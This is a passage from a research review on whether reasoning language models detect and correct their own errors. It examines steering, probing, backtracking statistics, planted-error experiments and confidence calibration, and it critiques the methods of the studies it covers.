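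The failures include the pair of models that Ward and colleagues studied, Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, for which steering closed between −5.5% and 1.2% of the gap. The two results are compatible, because a base model can have a representation that later triggers backtracking and still lack the skill to do anything useful after backtracking. Ye and colleagues' small models similarly needed far more training to correct errors than to detect them. Another possible explanation is that the vectors for the distilled models were poor, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

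For monitoring, when a model uses a reasoning skill matters more than how it carries it out, and in this experiment the reasoning model always chose when. Timing clearly mattered. With the full method, steering closed about 77% of the gap for the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning. When the program steered at random positions instead, the figure fell to −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. But a model can have good timing without detecting errors. It could learn to check results after every long calculation, and that habit would also have improved the base model's score.

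### Steering with the model's confidence

The directions so far came from examples of reasoning behaviour. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, started instead from the model's assessment of its own answer, which is closer to the question. They studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models at the points where a trace proposes an answer and could stop. At each point they inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the probability of each digit. They then subtracted the average hidden state for low confidence from the average for high confidence to get a confidence direction.

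They then removed the inserted sentence and added this direction at the end of the proposed answer. The probability that the next word was "wait", "but" or something similar fell by 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model. Subtracting the direction raised it by 0.36 to 0.42. When they kept steering for the rest of the trace, steering toward higher confidence shortened the trace by an average of 1,323 tokens and removed about four further proposed answers. Steering toward lower confidence lengthened it by 2,511 tokens.

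Cheng and colleagues computed a second direction by comparing final proposals with earlier ones. It controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction but barely changed the confidence the models reported. The two directions are almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. When translated into words, the confidence direction in one model runs from "questionable" to "flawless", while the negative end of the second direction corresponds to words such as "However" and "But". The second direction therefore seems to act near the output, on the choice between stopping and continuing, while the confidence direction seems to act on something that also informs the model's stated confidence.

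Cheng and colleagues compared steering with changing the text. Replacing a proposal with a more confident sentence changed the probability of a backtracking word by +1% to −6%, while steering a single token lowered it by 48% to 71%. Adding a confident sentence after the proposal had a larger effect than replacing it, and was more effective than steering at making the model end its reasoning soon afterwards. The models evidently respond to confidence in the text as well as in their hidden states.

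It is less certain whether the models use this direction without steering. In two of the models, the strength of the confidence direction was moderately correlated with whether the model stopped at that proposal (0.49 and 0.64, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B the correlation was zero, although in all three models higher confidence went with a lower probability of a backtracking word. Only the two models with a correlation had been trained with reinforcement learning. That fits the difference Venhoff and colleagues found, but one distilled model is not enough to establish it. Cheng and colleagues say that steering shows what the direction can do, not how much the models normally rely on it.

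Confidence is also not quite an error signal. In about 87% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, yet it made about eight proposals per trace, so most of these backtracks can't have corrected a wrong answer. A model that keeps checking until it is confident enough would still be monitoring and controlling its reasoning, perhaps wastefully. But it would be detecting errors only if its confidence were lower when its answer was wrong, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether their direction distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

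### Where an error judgment comes from

Kumaran and colleagues traced the source of an error judgment more precisely, though outside of step-by-step reasoning. They focused on the line break that follows the model's answer, since the hidden state there can draw on the question and the answer but not on the later request to verify. A probe on this state predicted whether Gemma would call its answer right or wrong with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers, the AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of the model's stated confidence and the probabilities of its tokens. (The probe predicts the model's verdict, which is often mistaken. Gemma still accepted 68% of its wrong answers.)

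One experiment tested whether the model uses this information by replacing the answer's tokens with averaged ones, so that the model could no longer tell what the answer was. Its ability to separate right from wrong answers, measured on a scale where 0 means none, dropped from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state only at the line break in layer 30 raised the score to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Probes could read the verdict just as well at some later positions, but restoring the states there had no effect.

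Removing the state at the line break, on the other hand, had no effect by itself. The last token of the answer carried much of the same information, and the line break's contribution became visible only when Kumaran and colleagues removed both states. In layer 27, the score was 0.82 with only the answer's last token removed and 0.31 with both removed. A researcher who removed only the line break's state would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use it. However, restoring a hidden state may also restore information about the answer itself, which the model could then judge afresh.

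Neither of the models Kumaran and colleagues tested is a reasoning model, so an error signal can influence behaviour without training on long traces. They suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on this same signal in the middle of a trace, and that this is why those models backtrack. This reuse explanation is still a hypothesis. In their experiment, they prompted the model to judge its answer, whereas a reasoning model has to start doubting without being asked.

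### Whether doubt follows the model's unspoken answer

Steering studies change the model. A complementary approach is to leave it unchanged and check whether its expressions of doubt coincide with changes in its hidden states. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater*, using DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. They trained probes to predict, from the hidden states up to any point in a trace, which option the model would eventually choose. A probe that read only one token's state at a time reached 32% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, while one that could weigh all the earlier tokens reached 88%.

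Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with a second language model that read the same partial trace and identified which answer, if any, the text was heading towards. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test of mostly factual knowledge, the probe could often identify R1's final answer before the reasoning had begun, long before the second model could identify it from the text. They call this pattern performative reasoning. In one trace, R1 wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe was over 90% confident in the final answer throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, the probe started out much less accurate and improved at about the same pace as the second model. Stopping R1 on the easier questions once the probe was 95% confident preserved 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

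They then looked at inflection points, their term for steps where the model backtracks, has a sudden realisation or reconsiders. For R1, 215 of 522 traces on the easier questions were consistently confident, meaning that the probe stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

| Inflection points per step | Consistently confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| of which backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
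| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.053 | 0.096 |

According to the abstract, inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, but the measured rates differ only roughly twofold. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, which implies that about 15% of its inflection points fell in traces where the probe's reading stayed steady throughout. For GPT-OSS, the same calculation gives about 10%.

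Even the twofold difference has other possible explanations. Consistently confident traces probably come from easier questions, and a model that expresses doubt whenever a question looks hard would produce the same pattern. The selection also excludes most traces in which the model switched answers, since the probe's confidence in one answer would normally fall before it rose for another. This partly explains why the remaining traces contain fewer reconsiderations. The probe also tracks which answer the model will give, right or wrong, so it can't show whether the model expresses doubt in response to errors.

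If shifts in the hidden states caused expressions of doubt, the two should also occur close together. Boppana and colleagues checked whether an inflection point was more likely within ten steps of a 20% change in the probe's leading answer. For R1 on the easier questions, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after such a shift. GPT-OSS showed a similar effect on the same questions, with reconsiderations following 59% of shifts and 35% of stretches without one. On the science questions, the effect disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. In some cases the shift followed the doubt, as one would expect if writing "wait" led the model to recalculate and change its answer. The results also changed substantially with the length of the window and the size of the shift, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no simple relationship in time between shifts and doubt.

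A more direct approach is to predict backtracking. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* found that reasoning models revise an earlier step in only 3% to 10% of a trace's chunks, and that these revisions cluster together. Surface features of the text predicted them with an AUROC of up to 0.80. Probes on hidden states did better, both at recognising a backtrack in progress and at predicting one in the next step. At a 5% false positive rate, the probes detected up to 47% of backtracks.

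If 60 chunks in 1,000 are backtracks, such a probe catches 28 of them and raises 47 false alarms, so most of its alarms are false. The study interprets the result as evidence of a structured internal state behind backtracking, but every word a model writes depends on its hidden states, so the surface features are more informative here. Their AUROC of 0.80 means that much of the timing of backtracking can be predicted from the text alone, without checking whether anything is wrong. The imitation answer predicts this, although a model that detects errors would also leave cues in its text.

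### Whether the doubt changes the answer

The second causal question begins once the model has written its doubt. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure how much a single step in a trace affects the final answer. They make small random changes to the numbers in the step, cut the trace off there, ask for the answer, and see how much the probability of the model's original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

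score = ½ ( |effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered| )

Suppose the step is a check that correctly gives 17 × 4 as 68. With the earlier steps intact, the probability of 408 is 0.97, and it falls to 0.87 if the check says 69 instead. With the earlier steps altered, it is 0.60 with the correct check and 0.10 with the altered one. The effects are 0.10 and 0.50, so the score is 0.30. If the model ignored the check, all of these differences would be close to zero. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. (The probabilities are invented.)

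By this measure, many of the steps that reasoning models write are decorative. On competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less. Some of these steps were checks of the model's own work. In some cases, the earlier steps contained an error and the check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also computed a direction from the difference between high- and low-scoring steps. Adding it to a step's hidden states could make the model use a check it had otherwise ignored.

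A low score doesn't mean that a check was pointless or that nothing triggered it. A check that confirms a correct result usually has no effect on the answer. Cutting the trace off after each step also hides any effect a "wait" has on what the model would have written next, and the method can't alter a sentence of doubt that contains no numbers. Most importantly, the score measures a step's effects, not its cause, so a real error signal could produce a "wait" that scores low because the model then ignores it.

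Models can also correct a mistake without expressing doubt. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning of four models. In one case, "3 + 4 = 6" led a model to finish its reasoning with $20, but it then gave the correct answer, $18. On school-level problems, the three distilled R1 models made such silent corrections in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the mistake openly in under 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 43% of cases and silently in 20%.

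Phan and colleagues attribute the silent repairs to a hidden ability to detect errors. Alternatively, the model may ignore its reasoning and solve the problem again while writing up the answer. The researchers tried to exclude this by hiding the question and by making the answer start with "Based on my thinking above", and the silent repairs continued. But even without the question, a model that writes up a solution from the trace has to work out 3 + 4 again, and it will usually get 7 whether or not it detected that the 6 was wrong.

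They also found a direction that distinguishes the hidden states of repaired answers from those of ordinary ones, and steering with it made the models better at identifying mistakes. In the largest model, this direction also promotes "Wait", "but" and "however", so its effect may come partly from making those words more likely. Silent repair was rare when the models made the mistakes themselves. The distilled 8-billion-parameter model ended its reasoning on a wrong answer in 17.5% of ordinary school-level problems, and its final answer was right in only 1.9%. Planted mistakes may be easier to repair because the model would seldom make them itself.

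### Removing the signal

Adding a vector shows that a model can be pushed into doubt, but testing whether its ordinary doubt depends on a signal requires removing that signal. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) comes close to this test. Steering pushed Meta's Llama-3.3-70B off topic while it was answering, and the model sometimes interrupted itself and started again. Twenty-six internal features were associated with these recoveries, and they were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages as in ordinary answers. Setting them to zero substantially reduced the number of new attempts but hardly affected the quality of the first attempt.

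The effect is selective, since the model lost some of its self-correction without becoming worse at answering. But the failures were unusual in that outside interference made the model drift off topic, which is very different from a slip in a calculation and plainly visible in the text. The study claims only that the features contribute to explicit self-correction, not that they form a well-understood monitoring circuit.

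*Backtracking is Decorative* applies the same approach to reasoning models. Removing the internal signal that drives backtracking roughly halved how often several model families backtracked, while accuracy stayed the same. In one model, the study identified four parts of the mechanism: a sensor, an evaluator that tracks whether the reasoning is on course to be correct, a gate that combines the two, and a part that writes the interrupting word. The base model already had all of these except the gate. This breakdown is the most detailed support so far for the reuse answer, although it comes from a single model.

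The title concerns the second causal question, whether backtracking improves the answer. The result is less surprising than it appears, because if most backtracks occur when the model already has its final answer, as Cheng and colleagues found, a model could lose half of them without becoming less accurate. The remaining half may also have included the useful ones. When Cheng and colleagues raised confidence from the start of a trace, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, and most of the loss disappeared when steering began only after 5,000 tokens. The drop is about six attempts out of 120, so it is only weak evidence that early backtracks help more than late ones.

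For the first question, a lower overall rate of backtracking is not enough, because it doesn't show which backtracks disappeared. Take the earlier example of a model that writes "wait" after 80% of wrong steps and 5% of right ones. These are the results one would expect from removing different things:

| What the intervention removes | "Wait" after wrong steps | "Wait" after right steps of equal difficulty |
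|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 5% |
| Half of the general tendency to write "wait" | 40% | 2.5% |
| The error signal | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, the model writes "wait" less often but just as selectively, since "wait" is still 16 times as likely after a wrong step as after a right one. It loses that selectivity only in the third row. The rate after right steps should stay constant. The overall rate can't distinguish between the two cases because it falls in both. If one step in ten is wrong, it drops from 12.5% to about 6% in the second row and 5% in the third.

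The model must also still predict ordinary text about as well as before and do simple arithmetic, such as multiplying 17 by 4, because an intervention that damages its reasoning in general could make it less selective about when it backtracks. Removing a random direction of the same size, or one that represents the difficulty of the problem, should not have the same effect as removing the error signal. Adding the error signal after a correct step should make the model go back and check that step.

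A negative result would need as much care. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can hold the same information in two places, so removing it from one may change nothing. In *Backtracking is Decorative*, the gate involved many directions at once, and steering along a few directions could not reproduce it. Before concluding that a model's doubt doesn't depend on an error signal, researchers would have to confirm that a newly trained probe can no longer find the signal anywhere the model could still use it.

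## Whether models hesitate and backtrack where they have gone wrong

Researchers can also look for monitoring in the text alone, by checking whether a model expresses doubt more often after wrong steps than after right ones. This works for any model whose reasoning is readable. But researchers often can't tell which steps are wrong, because most studies of natural traces check only whether the final answer was right.

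### Hit rates and false alarms

The hit rate is the share of wrong steps after which a model expresses doubt, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps after which it does. Suppose two models each write 1,000 steps and get 100 of them wrong. The first writes "wait" after a random 20% of its steps, and the second writes it after 70% of its wrong steps and 5% of its correct ones.

| | Random doubt | Selective doubt |
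|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after wrong steps | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| "Wait" after right steps | 180 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Total | 200 | 115 |
| Share of "waits" that follow an error | 10% | 61% |

The first model flags a fifth of its errors without detecting any of them. It also writes "wait" almost twice as often as the second, so counting the word would rank the two models in the wrong order.

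If e is the share of steps that are wrong, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of doubts that follow an error = eH / (eH + (1 − e)F)

This share depends on how common errors are. If 2% of steps were wrong, only 22% of the second model's doubts would follow an error, even though it would distinguish wrong steps from right ones just as well. A trace full of needless checks can therefore come from a model that makes few errors and detects them well. Comparing H with F avoids this problem. Researchers also have to decide how soon after an error a doubt must come to count as a hit, since a model may not flag an error from step 3 until step 9.

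### More backtracking in failed attempts

Reasoning models backtrack more when they end up wrong. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four models attempt each of 90 competition problems 20 times, and counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm". The table gives the average number of these words per trace and the average number of tokens per such word.

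| Model | Words, right answers | Words, wrong answers | Tokens per word, right | Tokens per word, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 106 | 269 | 88 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95 | 352 | 117 | 63 |
| QwQ-32B | 182 | 269 | 70 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 188 | 323 | 92 | 102 |

Wrong traces contain more of these words partly because they are longer. Length explains the whole difference for R1, whose wrong traces contain slightly fewer of these words for their length than its right ones. For the other three models, wrong traces still had more of them when Hassid and colleagues compared traces of similar length. The count is crude, though, because "but" often marks an ordinary contrast.

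In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied when backtracking happens in 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They had the same model score how strongly each line reconsidered something. On the 2024 problems, 21% to 25% of lines in the last twentieth of wrong attempts were at least moderate backtracks, compared with 4% to 5% in right attempts. Wrong attempts also averaged almost five groups of two or more backtracks close together, compared with about two in right attempts. The differences were in the same direction in 11 other pairings of model and problem set, though they were often small on graduate-level science questions.

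Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi conclude that an early, isolated repair is often compatible with success and that late clusters of repairs signal trouble. The evidence for the first claim is weaker once trace length is taken into account. On the 2024 problems, the first moderate backtrack came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in incorrect ones. But correct traces were much shorter, with a median of 5,752 words against 14,898, so relative to those medians, the first backtrack came about a third of the way through a correct trace and a fifth of the way through an incorrect one.

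The late clusters are also partly what one would expect from any model that stops once it reaches an answer it accepts, because attempts that haven't reached one continue with more revisions.

Their own example shows that a cluster of doubts in a failed attempt can include a correct detection. The problem asks for the smallest number whose fourth power plus one is divisible by 17², and the model was trying numbers of the form 2 + 17t. Its expansion should have left −17 on one side of an equation, but it had −16, and it concluded that no solution existed. It then wrote that a theorem guarantees a solution, so the mistake had to be in the expansion. This is a hit, and the model also located the error correctly. The attempt still counts as wrong because its final answer was 134, which satisfies the condition, but the smallest such number is 110.

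### Why doubt goes with wrong answers

Hard problems cause both errors and doubt, so a model's doubt can look well placed even if it only reflects difficulty. A probe can look like an error detector for the same reason. When Hassid and colleagues sorted the problems by how often each model solved them, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model used about 5,300 tokens on the easiest third and 15,700 on the hardest. Matching traces by length or relative position doesn't remove the effect of difficulty.

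Comparing attempts at the same problem controls for the problem's difficulty, but even then, a model that monitors itself well can be right less often when it expresses doubt. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times and makes a mistake in 40 attempts. It expresses doubt in exactly those 40 and repairs 20 of them. Attempts with doubt are then right only 50% of the time, while attempts without doubt are always right. A model that expressed doubt at random would show no difference, on average, between the two groups.

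This matters for interpreting Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, who compared reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. They had GPT-4o label 15,282 responses by 15 models for nine kinds of behaviour, and for each behaviour b computed

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

Reasoning models corrected themselves in 21% to 55% of responses, depending on the test, compared with 3% to 15% for ordinary models. They also expressed uncertainty more often, in 25% to 85% of responses compared with 4% to 28%. But among the language-only models, the lift, which measures how strongly a behaviour goes with correct answers, was only +12 points for self-correction and −14 for expressed uncertainty. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had one of the highest lifts, at +80 points, but reasoning models showed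 it no more often than ordinary ones. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning does not mainly amplify the behaviours that go with correct answers.

The +80-point result is suspect because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it assigned the labels. Responses it labelled as well calibrated were right 99.6% of the time, so the label seems to measure little more than whether the answer was right.

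Comparing attempts at the same problem is more informative. Qwen3-4B attempted each of 250 maths problems eight times. In its thinking mode, attempts with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same problem, while attempts that expressed uncertainty differed from the others by under 1 point. Among responses in which GPT-4o had found some failure, those with self-correction were right 39 points more often. Knowing the answer may have affected these labels too, because a change from wrong to right is easier to recognise as a correction than the reverse. Even so, treating every hesitation as a correction probably mixes two different behaviours.

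### Whether changes of mind improve answers

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, ask whether the "aha moments" in reasoning traces make answers better. They trained small models with reinforcement learning on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and had GPT-4o mark traces in which the model abandoned one strategy for another. Such changes occurred in about 6% of more than a million traces. For the main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, traces with a change were right 2.57% of the time and the rest 16.44%.

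That comparison is mostly an artefact of pooling the tasks. The model changed strategy most often on the sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved. In maths alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, a gap of about 18 points. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank to about 8 points, so problem difficulty accounted for more than half of the original gap. They found no clear effect in crosswords.

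They conclude that changes of mind are symptoms of unstable reasoning rather than a mechanism for self-correction. The remaining 8 points can't establish this, because a model that changes strategy only when it is in trouble would show the same pattern. Stronger support comes from maths, where changes of mind were less common in traces with more spread-out next-word probabilities. They should have been more common there if the model changed its mind because it was uncertain. The main model improved only from 31% to 35% in maths with training, and it had not trained on deliberation traces. The study is therefore better evidence about reinforcement learning on small models than about models that imitate such traces.

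Telling the model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to reconsider on its own. After each maths answer, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked the model again, adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", and accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 23% of the wrong answers became right, and about 23% of the right answers became wrong. Accuracy rose because there were about twice as many wrong answers as right ones to begin with. Nothing here suggests that the model was good at recognising which of its first answers to keep.

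Larger reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, located every candidate answer in traces by eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. More than 90% of the stretches of reasoning between one candidate and the next confirmed the earlier answer, and for most models under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first candidate used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models also produced more candidates on easier problems, where the first was more likely to be right. If rechecking counts as doubt, this looks like a high false-alarm rate. However, the analysis leaves out mistakes that a model fixes before it reaches any answer, such as the wrong product in the pencil example, which could be fixed before the total.

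Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers. Training on the longest traces instead of the shortest improved accuracy by about 4 points. Nearly all of this came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. This is only weak evidence that training on traces doesn't teach a model to catch its errors, because the researchers had selected traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times. The extra text in the longer traces therefore mostly confirmed right answers and could hardly have taught the models to reject wrong ones.

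Models also miss errors when they have room to reason at length. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), a model answered questions first directly and then with full reasoning. When the direct answer was wrong, the reasoning often reached the same wrong answer.

To measure how often models catch naturally occurring errors, someone must first find the errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) does this for language models that carry out tasks step by step, for example on websites. On web tasks, the models recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors (33%), typically in two steps. But a website shows the result of each action, so a model can learn from the next page that something has gone wrong, whereas written reasoning provides no such feedback.

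### Errors planted in a model's reasoning

Researchers who insert an error into a trace know where the mistake is, and they can insert a correct step in the same way for comparison. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted successful traces by nine reasoning models at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. They made one of seven changes and let the same model continue eight times. Two of the changes added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, and three inserted random characters, an encyclopaedia paragraph or the opening of an unrelated train of thought. The other two were meant to be harmless: a correct step by another model, and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far.

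The models nearly always recovered, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) did worst, and early interruptions hurt recovery more than late ones. The test was lenient because it used only problems that every model had already solved. A model interrupted late may already have written the answer, and one interrupted early can solve an easy problem again without noticing the planted step.

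At least one of the planted errors was actually a correct step. The example problem is to find a two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times itself when a 5 is placed in front of it. The supposedly wrong step states that the new number is 500 plus the original, "which is 12 less than 9 times the original number", as the problem requires. If many of the planted steps were correct, the results would overstate how well the models recover from errors and understate how often they doubt them.

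Another language model then judged whether each of the 20 sentences after an interruption expressed doubt. In undisturbed traces, 15.3% of sentences did. These traces had reached the right answer, so either the models had repaired many small mistakes or much of their doubt was unnecessary.

Doubt rose immediately after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose least after the correct step and strongly after both the misleading insertions and the noise. This is some evidence that doubt is selective, but also that anything unexpected raises it. After one correct step by another model, DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct", and gave the reason. By the definition above this is a false alarm, though a minor one, since the model checked the step and kept it.

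The paraphrase had the opposite effect. It removed most of the hesitant phrases from the earlier reasoning, leaving doubt in 6.8% of sentences, and the models then expressed doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they wrote. Their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, and when the paraphrase came early, several models wrote about 60% less. How often these models express doubt therefore depends partly on how often the preceding text does, as one would expect from imitation. The fall in accuracy suggests that the lost doubt had been useful, but a paraphrase changes other things too, and shorter reasoning could reduce accuracy by itself.

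Von Recum and colleagues also tried adding "Wait" after each interruption in logic problems. This raised the models' recovery rate by less than one percentage point when the interruption was a wrong step, compared with 7 to 21 points when it was the unrelated opening. The models evidently needed little help with isolated wrong steps but sometimes went along with a change of subject.

Models recover much less well when the planted material replaces their reasoning from the start. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested distilled R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked whether a piece of reasoning addressed the given question, the larger models almost always recognised irrelevant reasoning. But when the same reasoning was placed at the start of their own trace, accuracy fell sharply, by up to 92% of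 its original value. The largest models did worse than the smallest when the irrelevant opening was short.

Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures after such openings. In 29 of them, the model stopped at least once to reconsider details of the irrelevant problem, but it didn't notice that it was solving the wrong one. Counting "aha moments" would have made these traces look well monitored. When the opening had reached a wrong answer or solved a slightly different question, adding "But wait, let me think again" improved accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but accuracy stayed far below its normal level.

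The amount of planted text probably explains most of the difference between these two studies. Von Recum and colleagues usually changed one step and kept the model's own correct reasoning before it, which still pointed towards the right problem. Yang and colleagues left the model only the question to return to. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested an intermediate case, a single wrong step at the start of the reasoning. This lowered most models' accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4% but did not affect Qwen3-235B-A22B, a very large model.

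### The same error in the user's text

A model that fails to correct a planted error may not know any better, or it may be able to see the error and still let it stand. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these cases by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. For example, the model sees the question what 1 + 1 is, followed by "The answer is 3." If the user wrote this sentence, an ordinary chat model explains that the answer is 2. If the sentence stands in the model's own answer, the model may simply end its turn. Tsui defines the blind spot as

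blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here means reaching the right final answer. If a model corrects 80% of the user's errors and 20% of the same errors in its own answer, its blind spot is 75%.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training, while reasoning models had a small or negative one. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot on maths problems shrank considerably, even though more than 98% of the traces were not about maths.

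| Blind spot | Trivial questions | School maths problems | Errors from real model solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83% | 97% | 89% |
| The same model after 5,306 traces | 9% | 35% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49% | 13% | 0.5% |

This is some of the clearest behavioural evidence that training on traces changes what a model does about errors. It fits the reuse answer, because the chat model could already correct these mistakes in someone else's text, and a small amount of training on other subjects was enough to make it correct them in its own. It also fits the training data. The median example in ordinary chat fine-tuning datasets contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while the median examples in two large sets of reasoning traces contained 30 and 170 such words.

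But part of the blind spot may be a habit of stopping. After writing "The answer is 3.", a chat model has finished its task and will usually end its turn, whereas it always has to reply to a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error makes the model continue, and this alone reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B corrected 12% of the errors in its own answers. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, about the same as with thinking on (84%). A model that had learned only to keep writing and recalculate would also lose most of its blind spot. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model isn't penalized for rechecking everything. The score is close to a hit rate, and the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

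Tsui also averaged the models' hidden states at the end of the error in each condition and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction that represents whose turn it is. Steering two models' states away from "my own answer" generally made them correct more of their errors, while steering by the same amount in a random direction mostly didn't. "Wait" hardly moved the states along this direction, so it must work in another way. The direction reflects a sentence's position in the conversation, regardless of whether the sentence is true, so a model that relies on it is using it to determine when to look for errors rather than to detect them.

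The blind spot explains only a small part of the errors that models make on their own. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models then corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They either lacked the knowledge to see the remaining mistakes or failed to apply it even when the mistakes came from the user.

### What planted errors leave out

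A planted error such as "17 × 4 is 78" may stand out because the model would seldom make that mistake itself. A model's own mistakes are usually steps to which it assigned a high probability, and whatever caused a mistake may also keep the model from noticing it. Recovery rates for planted errors therefore probably overstate how often models catch their own.

Correcting a planted error also shows only that a model can proofread. The experimenter chose the mistake and the model never guessed, so the test can't show whether the model registers that it was guessing, which is the kind of monitoring that matters most to conceptual doubt.

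One way to look for monitoring beyond proofreading is to ask what prompted each correction. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) sorts self-corrections into those that respond to evidence, such as a contradiction, and those that begin with a suspicion. A correct suspicion would be more interesting, because nothing in the written reasoning would explain it. But the study covers only corrections in responses that reached the right answer, so it can't show how often suspicion is misplaced or leads a model to a wrong answer.

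Reasoning training seems to improve models' ability to find mistakes in written reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues asked models to find the first mistake in reasoning from an existing benchmark. On multi-step arithmetic, QwQ-32B found it in 90% of cases and GPT-4, an older model without reasoning training, in 44%. The advantage isn't universal. The ordinary and thinking versions of one Qwen3 model both scored about 76% on arithmetic, though on sorting words the ordinary version scored 3% and the thinking version 51%.

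They also had each model continue the other's traces after planting errors and other disturbances. QwQ-32B recovered on 99.3% of problems when it continued its own traces and on 97.1% when it continued those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small model recovered on 65.3% with its own traces and 67.1% with QwQ's. Recovery depended almost entirely on which model continued the trace rather than which had written it.

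## Whether confidence judgments separate right answers from wrong ones, and carry over to new domains

Psychologists measure skill at a task (type-1 performance) separately from skill at judging one's own answers (type-2 sensitivity). *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. The distinction matters here because training on deliberation traces usually makes a model more accurate, which can make it appear better at monitoring its reasoning even when its monitoring hasn't improved.

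### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and attaches high or low confidence to each answer. (These figures are invented.)

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60 right answers | 45 | 15 |
| 40 wrong answers | 10 | 30 |

The hit rate here is the share of right answers given with high confidence, 45/60 = 0.75. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, 10/40 = 0.25. For expressed doubt, a hit was a doubt that followed an error. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 30 = 1,350 pairs, and the two are tied in 900. Counting each tie as half a pair gives an AUROC of (1,350 + 450)/2,400 = 0.75. With two levels of confidence, the AUROC always equals (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2.

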